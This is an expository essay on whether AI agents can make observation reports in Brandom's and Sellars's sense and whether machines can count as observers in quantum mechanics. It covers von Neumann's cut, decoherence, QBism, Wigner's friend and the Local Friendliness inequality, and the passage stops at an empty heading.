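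One might object that scientific observation has more to do with receiving information than with anyone's direct response. The philosopher Dudley Shapere defended this kind of view in a 1982 article, "The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy". Astrophysicists said they could observe the centre of the sun, and Shapere thought they meant it literally. Light from the sun's core takes many thousands of years to escape, and matter absorbs and re-emits it so often that it reveals little about where it started. Neutrinos, which barely interact with matter, escape within seconds. The chemist Raymond Davis detected them with a tank of nearly 400,000 litres of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota mine. About once every two days, a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the tank into a radioactive argon atom, which Davis's team could extract and count. On Shapere's definition, scientists directly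 observe an object if an appropriate receptor, which doesn't have to be a human sense organ, receives information from it and nothing interferes with the information on the way.

Shapere's case shows that observation doesn't need human senses. Brandom would agree, since he thinks nothing real is in principle unobservable. But the case doesn't show that observation is possible without claims. If everyone had left the mine, the tank would have kept producing argon, but it would be odd to say the tank was observing the sun. Physicists needed theories of the sun, neutrinos and the tank to use a count of argon atoms as evidence, and Shapere emphasized how much observation depends on such background knowledge.

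Some of that knowledge turned out to be wrong. Davis kept finding about a third as many neutrinos as theorists predicted. Physicists eventually learned that, before reaching the Earth, many of the neutrinos had changed into types his tank couldn't detect. Discovering this required someone who could ask what a low count was evidence for. So Shapere's observers must still make a claim, although they may reach it by a longer calculation than Sellars would allow for an observation report.

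One could also object that observing takes more than making a claim. In *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*, deVries and Coates point out that for Sellars, seeing something green also involves a sensory state, which Brandom mostly leaves out. In ordinary perception this state causes the report, but the report is about the object. A sensor's signal could play the same causal role in a machine. Whether the machine would then have anything like a sensation matters more to whether it sees the bath than to whether it can report on it.

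### Is a reliable response enough?

Reliabilists find the second premise, that claims require mastery of inferences, too demanding. They hold that a true belief can be knowledge because a dependable process produced it, even if the believer can't justify it. In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, Brandom contrasts this approach with the tradition since Plato that defines knowledge as justified true belief. The philosopher David Armstrong compared noninferential knowledge to the reading of a good thermometer. If a dependable response is enough for knowledge, a thermometer may seem to know the temperature of the bath.

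But Armstrong's comparison was that a person's belief could match the facts as reliably as a thermometer's reading does, which doesn't imply that a thermometer has beliefs. For Sellars and Brandom, believing that the bath is hot already requires the concept of heat. One can therefore accept that a bather knows the water is hot even if she can't say how she knows, and still deny that the thermostat knows anything. Reliabilism gives a good reason to drop the demand for justification, but a much weaker reason to drop the demand for concepts.

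Reliability is also hard to establish because it depends on where the instrument is used. The learned instrument that reported boiling water as 85 °C is reliable in the 25 °C laboratory where an engineer trained it and unreliable in the boiler room. Its reliability across the whole building depends on how many rooms are close to 25 °C. Brandom concludes from similar cases that an account of knowledge based on objective probabilities can't give a stable answer to whether a belief is knowledge. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that the problem doesn't undermine an account based on conditional probabilities, roughly how likely someone is to hold a belief if it is true and how likely if it is false. These probabilities are more precise than a general judgment of reliability, but in the boiler room one would still have to decide which conditions to include when calculating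 them.

### Which abilities a language model has

The third premise, that instruments have no mastery of inference, is true of thermocouples and thermostats but much less plausible for a language model. A language model can explain what follows from the claim that a bath is at 100 °C, what evidence would support that claim and what would rule it out. Without a sensor, such a model has roughly the opposite problem to the parrot's, because it can handle inferences involving "hot" but has no reliable response to hot things.

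Brandom calls moves between sentences empty when nothing connects any of them to the world. This doesn't mean every concept needs its own connection. People could use the concept of Pluto before anyone could see it, because they could observe other things. A model without sensors seems to lack even those observations, unless its input text counts. Brandom suggests that a listener can directly hear what someone is saying, as well as the noises they make. If so, a model that reliably responds to the meaning of a message might be observing what the user said. That connection to the world would be limited, and the model still couldn't observe the bath, but its concepts might not be entirely empty.

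Inferentialists, who explain the meaning of words by their role in reasoning, disagree about whether perception contributes to meaning. Most readers take Brandom to include rules that link perception to claims among those that give words their meaning, such as the rule that anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say "The ball is red." Simonelli (2023), in *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, argues that such a rule can't explain what "red" means, because one must already know what red things are to apply it. He would explain the meaning of "red" entirely by inferences between sentences, including inferences about who can see what. For example, if the ball is in front of Ann, the ball is red and the lighting is good, then Ann sees that the ball is red.

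If Simonelli is right, a language model could in principle have the whole concept of red without a camera. It still couldn't report that a particular ball is red, because it wouldn't be responding to the ball. The philosopher Timothy Williamson doubts that inferences between sentences could by themselves explain how words refer to things outside language. Some other theories explain this by a word's causal history.

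Adding a sensor gives the model some of both abilities. Reading the digits from a program doesn't necessarily make its report secondhand, because the physicist's report also depends on intermediate steps, and Brandom still counts it as a report of mu-mesons. It matters more whether the same system connects the response to the concept. The model uses the figure as a premise if its advice about getting into a bath changes when the figure does. If the bath heats up and the model changes its figure but still says that the water is safe, it has a label for the temperature and a separate stock of sentences about heat.

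Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think that even this competence isn't enough. They say that AI outputs, like the parrot's squawks, have no conceptual content. They acknowledge that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured and can't also be green. But they reply that grasping a concept extends to action, and that ChatGPT can't stop when a light turns red or be held responsible for failing to stop.

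The part of this reply about action no longer applies to AI systems in general. An AI agent can switch off a heater because the water is too hot and explain why. Driverless cars, which Sparrow and Flenady mention at the start of their article, routinely stop at red lights. The part about responsibility is harder to answer.

### Knowing one's own reliability

Sellars requires more than a reliable response and a concept. As deVries and Coates put it, an utterance expresses observational knowledge only if it is a reliable symptom of the fact it reports and the speaker knows that it is. The speaker must be able to reason from "I'm inclined to say this is green" to "It probably is green."

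Sellars uses the example of John, who works in a tie shop, to show how people learn the limits of their reliability. After the shop installs electric lighting, John keeps calling ties green that turn out to be blue in daylight. He learns to say "It looks green" when he is indoors. In Brandom's reading, John is still inclined to call the tie green but doesn't endorse that claim, so he isn't reporting anything. But deVries and Coates think "It looks green" is a true or false report of John's experience. They point out that people reason from such statements, as when someone says an alley looks dangerous and suggests another way.

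An AI agent can do something similar when it writes "The sensor gives 85 °C, but I don't trust the correction." It endorses a claim about the output of the sensor and its program, but not one about the temperature of the bath. This is close to what the physicist does when retreating from a claim about the particle to a claim about the trail, and the agent can do it without having an experience to report.

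*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reviews experiments on models' knowledge of themselves, which bear on whether an agent knows how reliable it is. Models have some ability to estimate what they know and to predict their own behaviour. Models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way can often describe that behaviour. In one experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and checked whether they influenced what the model said about its own state. He found a limited form of introspection that was highly unreliable and depended on context.

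Introspection may not matter much for the bath. John discovered his errors by taking ties outside and listening to other people. An agent could likewise record its reports, compare them with a reference thermometer and learn that it is accurate to within 1 °C in rooms at 25 °C. A technician knows the reliability of her own readings in much the same way. A model that merely repeats an accuracy figure from its instructions meets the demand less well, although people also take much of what they know about their own reliability on trust.

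Philosophers disagree about how strict this requirement should be. Brandom makes a concession to externalism, the view that facts outside a person's awareness can help make a belief knowledge. McDowell (2018) rejects this concession in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, arguing that experience not only causes observational beliefs but is also among the observer's reasons for them. An agent with excellent records but no experience would do better by Brandom's standard than by McDowell's.

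### Being held to a claim

For Brandom, making a claim also means undertaking a commitment. Someone who reports that the bath is at 100 °C allows others to rely on the report and owes them reasons if they object. Sparrow and Flenady use this idea to argue that machines can't assert anything, because asserting is an action for which the speaker is responsible and machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. They conclude that a machine's output isn't testimony and is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

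They draw on a distinction of Brandom's. A listener can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. When a person makes the report, the listener can also use what the person said as a premise. Yet people already use the outputs of AI agents as premises. If an agent reports that the bath is at 100 °C because the water is boiling and the corrected voltage matches, a reader can reason from any of these statements, check them separately and ask the agent to defend them.

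It is also doubtful that being responsible for a claim requires full moral responsibility. Brandom's five-year-old makes a claim when she says that the house is on fire, and adults hold her to it by asking for her evidence, though few of them would treat her as a full moral agent. If being answerable for a claim can require no more than this, a machine's lack of moral agency doesn't settle whether it can make one.

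Fenoglio has a different reason for denying that language models make commitments. He thinks commitment is a position in a social practice, not a capability. To hold that position, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanctions, and must bear the consequences when others stop relying on what the speaker says. On this account, no test of a model's behaviour could show that it holds such a position, and Fenoglio says he intends this consequence. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this standing.

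His view has an awkward consequence. Two identical agents monitoring two baths could write the same sentences for the same reasons, yet only one would be making observation reports if only that one belonged to an institution that held it to account. Brandom accepts something similar for people. A seventeen-year-old may understand a thirty-year loan better than some twenty-two-year-olds do, but only the older person's signature commits anyone to repaying it. He thinks the community decides when to start treating someone's words as commitments, rather than discovering a hidden boundary. If he is right, the status of AI reports depends partly on a decision that people haven't yet made.

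The decision needn't be arbitrary, since the speaker must be good enough at anticipating and fulfilling the responsibilities involved. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that current models don't meet this requirement. He distinguishes following a rule from behaving in line with one. Children learn a language from people who treat what they say as right or wrong and hold them responsible for it, whereas developers train models to match statistical patterns in text, even when they add human feedback. Sambrotta therefore calls models' statements simulated assertions. He also rejects the suggestion that models, like young children, are partway to asserting, because he thinks models respond to a different kind of norm.

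This contrast between children and models is weaker than it looks. On Brandom's account, children learn basic inferences by acquiring further reliable responses, this time to other people's sentences. They become speakers when they have enough of this skill and others acknowledge it. So learning inferences as statistical patterns doesn't show that a model lacks the skill, although it may still lack the acknowledgement.

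Other inferentialists are more sympathetic to language models. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) presents inferentialism as a useful framework for understanding them, but asks on what grounds they could count as rational agents. It argues that models' outputs don't describe the structure of the world, and that truth and meaning emerge only in models' exchanges with people or other machines. This fits a chatbot better than the agent in the boiler room, because if that agent reports that the water is hot and it is cold, the report is wrong whatever its listeners think.

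There is little direct evidence on how well models keep the commitments they appear to make. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applied Brandom's standard to one short answer from the model Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The answer was coherent, but the model didn't clearly acknowledge when it was withdrawing something it had said. A single answer on a policy question can't establish much about models in general, let alone about temperature reports, but it suggests what to look for. If an agent reports at noon that the bath is safe and learns at one o'clock that its sensor was faulty, it should withdraw the report, tell whoever relied on it and reconsider any other readings from the same sensor. An agent whose memory ends with each conversation can't do this unless someone gives it a record of what it said.

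## Who counts as an observer in quantum mechanics

Suppose a detector measures whether an electron's spin is up or down and writes the result to a disk. An AI agent reads the file and then deletes it, and no person ever sees the result. For Brandom, whether the agent made an observation report depends on whether it applied a concept and whether others can hold it to the claim. In quantum mechanics, the question is instead when the spin measurement came to have a definite result, and whether the AI had anything to do with it.

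### The movable boundary

When someone measures an electron's spin along a vertical axis, the result is always up or down. Before the measurement, the electron can be in a superposition of both, for example

(|up⟩ + |down⟩) / √2

The chance of each result is the square of its coefficient, so up and down each have a chance of 1/2. An electron in this superposition differs from one that is already up or down without anyone knowing which. The electron in the superposition always comes out as "right" when measured along a particular horizontal axis, while an electron that is definitely up or down does so only half the time.

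Under the collapse postulate, this state jumps to |up⟩ or |down⟩ when the detector measures the spin. Applying the Schrödinger equation to the detector as well gives a joint state instead:

(|up⟩|detector "up"⟩ + |down⟩|detector "down"⟩) / √2

The detector now matches the electron in each part, but there are still two parts. Including the disk and the AI makes each part longer, and the equation never removes either part. To get a single result, textbooks stop using the equation at some point and apply the postulate instead.

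The mathematician John von Neumann discussed where to draw the line between the observed system and the observer in his 1932 book on quantum mechanics. Information Philosopher's *Locating the Heisenberg/von Neumann "Cut" (the Schnitt)* reproduces a passage in which he follows a temperature reading from a thermometer's mercury to its scale, to the observer's retina and into the brain. He wrote that however far one goes, at some time one must say "and this is perceived by the observer".

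Von Neumann proved that the predictions don't depend on where one draws the boundary between the observer and the observed system. One can count the detector as part of the observer and apply the postulate to the electron, or count it as part of the observed system and apply the postulate only when a person looks at it. As Laudisa explains in *Between Myth and History* (2025), both methods give the same statistics for the electron, and von Neumann concluded that the position of the boundary is largely arbitrary.

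This proof covers only measurements on the electron alone. Someone who could measure the electron and the detector together could in principle test whether the pair is in the joint state above. The pair would always pass this test if nothing had collapsed, but only half the time if it had already collapsed to one part or the other. Nobody can do this with a real detector, because it would require control over a vast number of particles. But because the test is possible in principle, where collapse happens is a question about physics, even if the answer makes no practical difference.

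The theory also doesn't restrict what can be an observer. In *Quantum Observer and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grinbaum (2013) remarks that a butterfly on Earth and a drop of methane on Titan would get the same probabilities if both measured the same system. Excluding the drop of methane requires an additional condition, and physicists have proposed several.

### Correlation

The weakest condition comes from relational quantum mechanics, which the physicist Carlo Rovelli proposed in 1996. For Rovelli, one system has information about another whenever the two are correlated. The detector therefore counts as an observer, as does a single atom inside it, and so does the AI once it has read the disk. Grinbaum contrasts this with the physicist Asher Peres's earlier remark that the two electrons in a helium atom are correlated, but no one would say each measures the other.

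Brukner (2021), in *Qubits are not observers*, gives a proof that correlation isn't enough for knowledge. Suppose the "observer" is a single qubit with states |U⟩ and |D⟩, and that these match the electron's spin as the detector's states did. Brukner makes two assumptions:

1. Whenever one can write the joint state as a sum of matching pairs, each of the observer's states in the sum is a state of knowing the electron's matching state.
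2. If two of the observer's states are states of knowing different things, they are perfectly distinguishable.

The trouble is that one can write the same joint state in more than one way:

(|up⟩|U⟩ + |down⟩|D⟩) / √2 = (|right⟩|+⟩ + |left⟩|−⟩) / √2

where |±⟩ = (|U⟩ ± |D⟩) / √2. By the first assumption, an observer in |U⟩ knows that the spin is up, and an observer in |+⟩ knows that it is right. By the second, |U⟩ and |+⟩ must be perfectly distinguishable. But a qubit in |+⟩ passes a test for |U⟩ half the time, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

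If we gave up the second assumption, "knowledge" would no longer guide action in the usual way, because nobody could reliably tell one state of knowledge from another. Giving up the first means that only one way of writing the joint state counts. This is natural for a measuring device, whose pointer positions stand out from the other states it could be in. Brukner concludes that an interaction becomes a measurement only when one can tell the observer's states apart, copy them and communicate them unambiguously. Both the AI's memory and the disk meet this condition.

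Andrea Di Biagio and Rovelli replied in *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States* (2021). They argue that the joint state describes the pair relative to some third system, so it can't be used to determine what is a fact for the qubit. They take Brukner's theorem to limit what "knowledge" can mean, and they agree that qubits aren't observers in the sense of agents that process information and make decisions. In their terms, the result became a fact relative to the detector when the detector interacted with the electron. The AI's reading made it a fact relative to the AI as well, but an interaction could also establish facts relative to a speck of dust on the disk.

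### A lasting record

A detector differs from a qubit partly because it can't keep a secret. Light and air molecules scatter off it differently depending on which result it shows, and they carry a trace of that result into the surroundings. Physicists call this process decoherence. If |E₁⟩ and |E₂⟩ are the states of the surroundings that go with "up" and "down", the test for the joint state of electron and detector comes out as yes with probability

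(1 + v) / 2

where v is the overlap between |E₁⟩ and |E₂⟩, taken here as a number between 0 and 1. With no trace in the surroundings, v is 1 and the answer is always yes. Suppose each scattered photon reduces the overlap by only 1%. After 1,000 photons, v is about 0.00004 and the probability is about 0.50002, so anyone who examines only the electron and the detector will find them behaving almost exactly as if they had collapsed.

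Decoherence doesn't select one of the results, because the Schrödinger equation still keeps both parts. Stoica (2021), in *Standard Quantum Mechanics without observers*, notes that decoherence therefore still needs an interpretation. Several options give observers no special role. One could accept that both results occur in separate branches of the world, or add particles with definite positions, as Louis de Broglie and David Bohm did. Other theories change the Schrödinger equation so that collapses happen at random. In Stoica's own proposal, the state collapses whenever a system would otherwise spread over states that look different on a large scale.

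On all of them, the detector has settled the matter before the AI opens the file. By then the result is in the disk, the detector's circuits and the air around them. When the AI reads the file, its memory comes to match the record, which adds one more factor to each part of the joint state:

(|up⟩|disk "up"⟩|AI "up"⟩ + |down⟩|disk "down"⟩|AI "down"⟩) / √2

The probabilities for the electron are still 1/2 and 1/2. Reading the result changed the AI's memory but not the result itself.

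Deleting the file doesn't undo the measurement either. Ordinary deletion often leaves the data in place until something overwrites it, and overwriting releases heat into the surroundings. *The view from a Wigner bubble* (Cavalcanti, 2021) describes how an imaginary experimenter with complete control over a sealed laboratory could undo a measurement by running the whole interaction backwards. This would erase the memory of the observer inside and return everything to its initial state. An AI that deletes a file doesn't have this control over its surroundings, such as the air in the room.

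### Everett's machines

The physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the wave function never collapses. To show that this was compatible with experience, he had to describe an observer within the theory, and he chose a machine. *"Relative State" Formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (Everett, 1957) describes an automatic device with sensors and a memory, whose actions depend on both what it senses now and what it has recorded. Such a machine could make a series of measurements and use the results to choose its next experiment. Everett thought one could justifiably say that "the machine has perceived A" if its memory represents A, because its future behaviour will be based on A.

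He defined a good observation by what happens when the electron already has a definite spin. The electron must stay as it was, and the machine's memory must record the spin. If the electron starts in a superposition, the Schrödinger equation then gives a combined state with two parts, one in which the memory contains "up" and one in which it contains "down". If the machine repeats the measurement, its memory reads "up, up" in one part and "down, down" in the other. In each part the memory holds a consistent record of a single result, as if the electron's state had collapsed.

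An AI agent with a sensor and a saved log fits Everett's description almost exactly. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* connects Everett's machines to the physicist James Hartle's later description of observers as biological or mechanical systems that gather and use information. Laux and Cavalcanti also require an observer to use the information it acquires to determine what it does next. By that standard, the AI is a better candidate for an observer than the disk, which only stores the result.

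Memory affects whether the AI remains an observer of this event. Everett deduces a machine's past experience from the current contents of its memory. If someone also wiped the AI's log, nothing in its memory would indicate that it had read "up", and it would fail Terris's requirement that an observer retain its records, even though nothing at the detector would have changed.

### An algorithm that identifies systems

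Another proposal, from Grinbaum (2010) in *Quantum observer and Kolmogorov complexity*, defines an observer as a system identification algorithm, because an observer must know what it is observing. An electron's state may change during an experiment, but the observer has to keep treating it as the same electron. Given a list of everything that can vary independently in the world, the algorithm marks the items that belong to the system under study. It could run on a brain or a computer.

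Grinbaum compares observers by Kolmogorov complexity, K, roughly the length of the shortest program that reproduces something. A system S is quantum for an observer X if K(S) < K(X), because X can then keep track of every detail of S. Otherwise X has to ignore some details, and S is classical for X. This might explain why people never see one another as quantum systems, since their complexities are about the same. It would also mean that people are quantum systems for an AI far more complex than a human, while the AI is classical for them.

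Grinbaum suggests a test of whether something much smaller than a person can be an observer. An experimenter would fire photons at a fullerene, a molecule of sixty carbon atoms, inside a sensitive calorimeter. In earlier experiments, fullerenes absorbed up to ten photons of a certain wavelength before breaking apart. He predicts a sudden rise in heat at about that point, because the molecule's memory will be full and it will have to erase something. But he acknowledges that this heat wouldn't be new physics. Someone who thinks fullerenes observe nothing could attribute the heat to the molecule breaking up, so the test could hardly settle whether the molecule had observed the photons.

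The detector in the disk case arguably passes Grinbaum's test already, since its engineers built it to pick out electrons. The AI could identify the electron more flexibly, for instance by noticing that some clicks came from stray radiation. This would make the AI a better observer, but it would still be studying a record the detector made.

### An agent that places bets

QBism treats a quantum state as one agent's degrees of belief about what it will find. If an agent gives "up" a probability of 1/2, it should consider fifty cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the result is up. When the agent learns the result, it updates its beliefs, and QBism takes collapse to be just this update.

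A QBist agent must be able to use quantum theory to guide its actions. Cavalcanti, who argues from the QBist position but doesn't consider himself a QBist, thinks this requires only a system that can get information from other systems and bet on its future observations accordingly. In his view, a relatively simple AI program could do this. If he is right, many current AI agents qualify, since they can calculate quantum probabilities and choose actions based on them.

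Some QBists may require more of an observer than the ability to bet. Christopher Fuchs, David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack hold that a measurement outcome is valid only for the agent experiencing it. If experiencing an outcome means receiving it and adjusting one's bets, the AI does so when it reads the file. If it means having a conscious experience, betting isn't enough.

QBists hold that outcomes are personal to agents, so in the disk case they wouldn't say that the detector had settled the result for everyone. If the AI is an agent, reading the file gives it an outcome, but this changes nothing for an engineer who never hears about it. Cavalcanti adds that in ordinary situations it makes practical sense to treat an event as having happened where and when trustworthy devices recorded it. The engineer can therefore say that the detector clicked at noon, even if she never learns what it registered.

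### A conscious mind

Eugene Wigner's 1961 argument for giving consciousness a special role starts with a friend who makes the measurement for him. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A quantum state gives all the possible knowledge about an object.
2. If Wigner applies the Schrödinger equation to his friend and the electron, he gets a joint state with two parts.
3. That joint state has properties that neither "the friend saw up" nor "the friend saw down" has.
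4. The friend did see one or the other, and to deny this would come close to solipsism.
5. So the joint state is wrong for the friend, although it would be right for an atom in her place.
6. So a conscious being has a different role in quantum mechanics from an inanimate device.

Everett would reject the fourth step as stated, because on his view the friend sees "up" in one part and "down" in the other. The move to the sixth step is also weak. Unlike an atom, the friend is conscious, but she is also large and warm and keeps records. It seems just as unnatural to deny that a printer had printed "up" before anyone entered the room, but few people would conclude that printers are conscious.

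Laudisa argues that von Neumann did not share Wigner's view, though many writers attribute it to him. Von Neumann wrote that how collapse happens "remains unexplained for the present", and he devoted about four pages of a 445-page book to the observer's perception. He said that the boundary could lie deep inside the observer's body, but he did not say that consciousness caused anything. If the boundary is arbitrary, it is hard to see how he could have believed in a physical collapse at one particular place.

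Wigner's proposal has the merit of predicting something different from ordinary quantum mechanics. In the example above, it predicts that a test for the joint state will fail half the time once a conscious being has looked, even if nothing has leaked into the surroundings. Cavalcanti suggests that future experimenters might check this with human-level AI agents running on large quantum computers. But if the joint state survived, a defender of Wigner could reply that the AI wasn't conscious.

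The philosophers David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have developed a more precise version. They use a measure of consciousness called integrated information, which depends on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and suppose that superpositions of different conscious states tend to collapse. They had to avoid the quantum Zeno effect, in which frequent measurement keeps a system from changing. Stoica explains that if a system is measured repeatedly at short intervals Δt, the chance of finding a change each time is proportional to Δt². There are 1/Δt measurements in one second, so the total chance of a change is roughly proportional to Δt and shrinks towards zero as the measurements become more frequent. If consciousness could never be in a superposition, this effect would stop an unconscious brain from ever waking up, so Chalmers and McQueen make the collapse gradual.

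Of the conditions in this list, consciousness is the only one under which the AI's reading might physically settle the electron's result. If the AI is conscious, the collapse happens when it reads the file. If it isn't, the electron, the detector and the AI all remain in a superposition after the file is gone, and perhaps no single result ever occurs. The philosopher Abner Shimony objected in 1963 that there was no evidence that minds could collapse superpositions, and no obvious explanation of why different observers would agree.

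In a discussion in Premkumar Immanuel's paper, Mathew Szydagis asks whether a non-conscious robot's measurement is "done" before a human checks it. In the similar case of an insect that detects a photon, Premkumar Immanuel counts the insect as an observer if a language user could have been there to examine it and mark the experiment as complete. By the same reasoning, the detector's measurement was complete because someone could have opened the file before the AI deleted it. This avoids leaving the result undecided, but it means that no one has to actually examine the result for the measurement to be complete.

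### Would excluding machines also exclude brains?

In the longer version of his thesis, published in *The Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (Everett, Wheeler and colleagues, 1973), Everett told a story about people who think that a result depends on them. An observer, A, measures a system in an isolated room and writes the result in a notebook. A week later a second observer, B, opens the door and tells A that the result was undecided until B came in. A replies that B has no reason to be complacent, because the whole scene may depend on another observer who hasn't arrived. Everett also opposed limiting observers to humans or animals. He argued that if every mental process has a physical counterpart, one must be able to conceive of machines that one would call observers.

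Michael Aiello turned a similar idea into a general principle in a 2026 preprint on the research repository Zenodo. The argument has three main steps:

1. In physics, information theory and cybernetics, an observer is a system that makes inferences from internal representations and produces irreversible records.
2. Large language models do this.
3. Any criterion that excludes them, if one applies it consistently, excludes biological observers too.

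Aiello has a financial interest in this work. He has filed three provisional US patent applications, and the preprint's abstract describes the work as their theoretical foundation. His research page also invites enquiries about commercial licences. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The argument works well against some objections. The objection that an AI only follows physical laws applies to brains too, since neurons also follow them. If every state meant nothing until someone else read it, the reader's brain states would also need an outside reader. The argument also works against someone who accepts that an observer is whatever can use quantum theory to place bets, but refuses to count a machine that places them as well as a physicist does.

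The first few conditions already include machines, so they don't need the argument. A machine can be correlated with another system, keep lasting records, have a memory and identify systems, and Everett used a machine as his main example. The second step of Aiello's argument may also prove less than it seems to. He reports that generating text with a trained model was measurably irreversible in all 270 runs he examined, but melting ice is irreversible too, so the claim that the model observes anything has to rest on its inferences.

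The argument can't settle whether an observer must be conscious. Aiello seems to accept this limit, since a companion paper explicitly excludes claims about experience. Someone who holds that only conscious beings can complete a measurement can consistently count people as observers and exclude machines, provided that people are conscious and the machines aren't. The same is true of QBists who take an outcome to be a conscious experience, and of Chalmers and McQueen, whose measure, integrated information, depends on a system's physical organisation and so could differ between a brain and a computer that give the same answers.

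Aiello's classification also contains a counterexample to his principle. He distinguishes observers that maintain their own boundaries, such as living things, from observers that depend on something else to maintain them, such as language models. A rule that observers must maintain themselves would exclude current language models without excluding animals. It might be a bad rule, since it is hard to see why an electron's spin should depend on whether the thing measuring it maintains itself. But the rule is consistent, so anyone who wants to reject it has to show that self-maintenance is irrelevant to observing.

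## Wigner's friend as a machine: the theorem and the experiments

Eugene Wigner's argument about his friend in the laboratory was informal, and nobody could test it. Physicists have since combined it with the setup of John Bell's 1964 theorem on distant, correlated particles to derive an inequality that experiments can check. The experiments need a friend whose measurement someone else can undo. Nobody can do this to a person, so the friends so far have been photons and small circuits on quantum computers. The most ambitious proposal would use an AI.

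### One friend and a distant partner

The simplest version has three observers. Charlie is the friend, and he works in a sealed laboratory that Alice controls completely. Bob is far away. Each run has four steps:

1. A source prepares two entangled qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩) / √2 and sends one to Charlie and the other to Bob.
2. Charlie measures his qubit, always in the same way, and gets a result c, which is +1 or −1.
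3. Alice picks one of two settings at random. With setting 1, she asks Charlie what he saw and takes his answer as her own result. With setting 2, she reverses everything that has happened in the laboratory since the qubit arrived, including the formation of Charlie's memory, and then measures the qubit herself in a different way.
4. Bob picks one of two ways of measuring his qubit at random.

After many runs, Alice and Bob compare their results. A₁ and A₂ stand for Alice's results with her two settings, and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's. The correlator ⟨A₁B₁⟩ is the average of the product of A₁ and B₁. It is +1 if the two results always agree, −1 if they never do and 0 if they agree half the time.

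When Alice uses setting 2, no record of c survives, even in Charlie's memory. The theorem concerns whether there was still a fact about what he saw.

### The two assumptions and the inequality

Local Friendliness combines two assumptions. The first, Absoluteness of Observed Events, means that whatever any observer observes is a single event, not a fact only for that observer or in one branch of the wave function. So if Charlie is an observer, c has one value in every run, including those that Alice reverses.

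Local Agency means that a free choice is uncorrelated with any relevant event outside its future light cone, the region that a signal from the choice could reach without travelling faster than light. Charlie's result therefore can't depend on the settings that Alice and Bob are about to choose, nor can Alice's result depend on Bob's setting or Bob's result on Alice's. Laux and Cavalcanti explain that the choices can come from a random device, without human free will, if the device shares no causes with the rest of the experiment.

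Together the assumptions imply that

S = −⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ − ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ − 2 ≤ 0

To see why, consider only the runs in which Charlie gets +1. Let b₁ and b₂ be Bob's average results in those runs, and a₂ Alice's average result when she reverses the measurement. When she asks Charlie instead, her result is always +1, so the two terms containing A₁ add up to b₂ − b₁. By Local Agency, Bob's averages stay the same when Alice changes her setting, and a₂ stays the same when Bob changes his. For any two results that are each +1 or −1, the average product is at least the size of the sum of their averages, minus 1. So

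−⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ ≤ 2 − |a₂ + b₁| − |a₂ + b₂| ≤ 2 − |b₂ − b₁|

Adding b₂ − b₁ gives at most 2, and subtracting 2 gives S ≤ 0. The same limit holds for the runs in which Charlie gets −1. It also holds for any mixture of the two kinds of run, because Local Agency prevents the settings from affecting how often each result occurs.

Quantum theory predicts a larger value. For this entangled state, the correlator is the cosine of the difference between the two measurement angles. If Charlie measures at 0°, Alice's own measurement is at 270° and Bob's are at 135° and 45°, the four correlators are

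- ⟨A₁B₁⟩ = cos 135° ≈ −0.707
- ⟨A₁B₂⟩ = cos 45° ≈ +0.707
- ⟨A₂B₁⟩ = cos 135° ≈ −0.707
- ⟨A₂B₂⟩ = cos 225° ≈ −0.707

Every term then adds 0.707, so S = 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83. S is largest when A₁ and B₂ always agree and the other three pairs always disagree. Averaged over the four pairs, Local Friendliness allows the desired result at most 75% of the time, while quantum theory allows it about 85% of the time.

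The prediction depends on Alice being able to undo what Charlie did. If his measurement had collapsed the state, running the laboratory backwards wouldn't restore the entanglement. Both correlators containing A₂ would be zero at these angles, and S would be √2 − 2, or about −0.59. A positive S is therefore evidence against collapse at Charlie's measurement as well as against Local Friendliness.

With two settings each, the inequality has the same form as one of Bell's, and *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) notes that the two kinds of limit differ only with three or more settings. Even with two settings, a violation rules out something different here, because Bell's derivation needs an additional assumption, for example that the results of all the measurements exist in advance, including those nobody makes. Many physicists respond to violations of Bell's inequalities by dropping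 that assumption. Cavalcanti and Wiseman (2021) point out in *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality* that this response isn't available here, because the Local Friendliness theorem doesn't use the assumption. The only measurement result it assumes to exist is one that Charlie has supposedly observed.

The theorem also doesn't assume that quantum theory is correct. It improves on an earlier argument by Časlav Brukner, which, according to *A review and analysis of six extended Wigner's friend arguments* (2023), needed stronger assumptions. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) calls it as rigorous as Bell's theorem, because its assumptions are precise and an experiment could in principle test them.

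### Why a photon didn't settle it

Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues, who published the theorem in 2020, also did a first experiment. The qubit was the polarization of a photon, and the friend was the path the same photon took. An optical device sent the photon along one of two paths depending on its polarization, so the path recorded the polarization. The experimenters could undo this recording by bringing the paths back together. Their results violated the inequalities.

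Whether this test refuted Local Friendliness depends on what counts as an observation, as it does in every such test. If a system observes a quantity whenever a suitable interaction gives it information about that quantity, as relational quantum mechanics holds, then Local Friendliness is false, apart from some technical loopholes. Anyone who finds it absurd that a path observed a polarization can keep both of its assumptions.

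As the friends become more sophisticated, a sceptic would have to reject more and more demanding conditions, and at some point it might be easier to give up Local Friendliness.

### The thoughtful theorem

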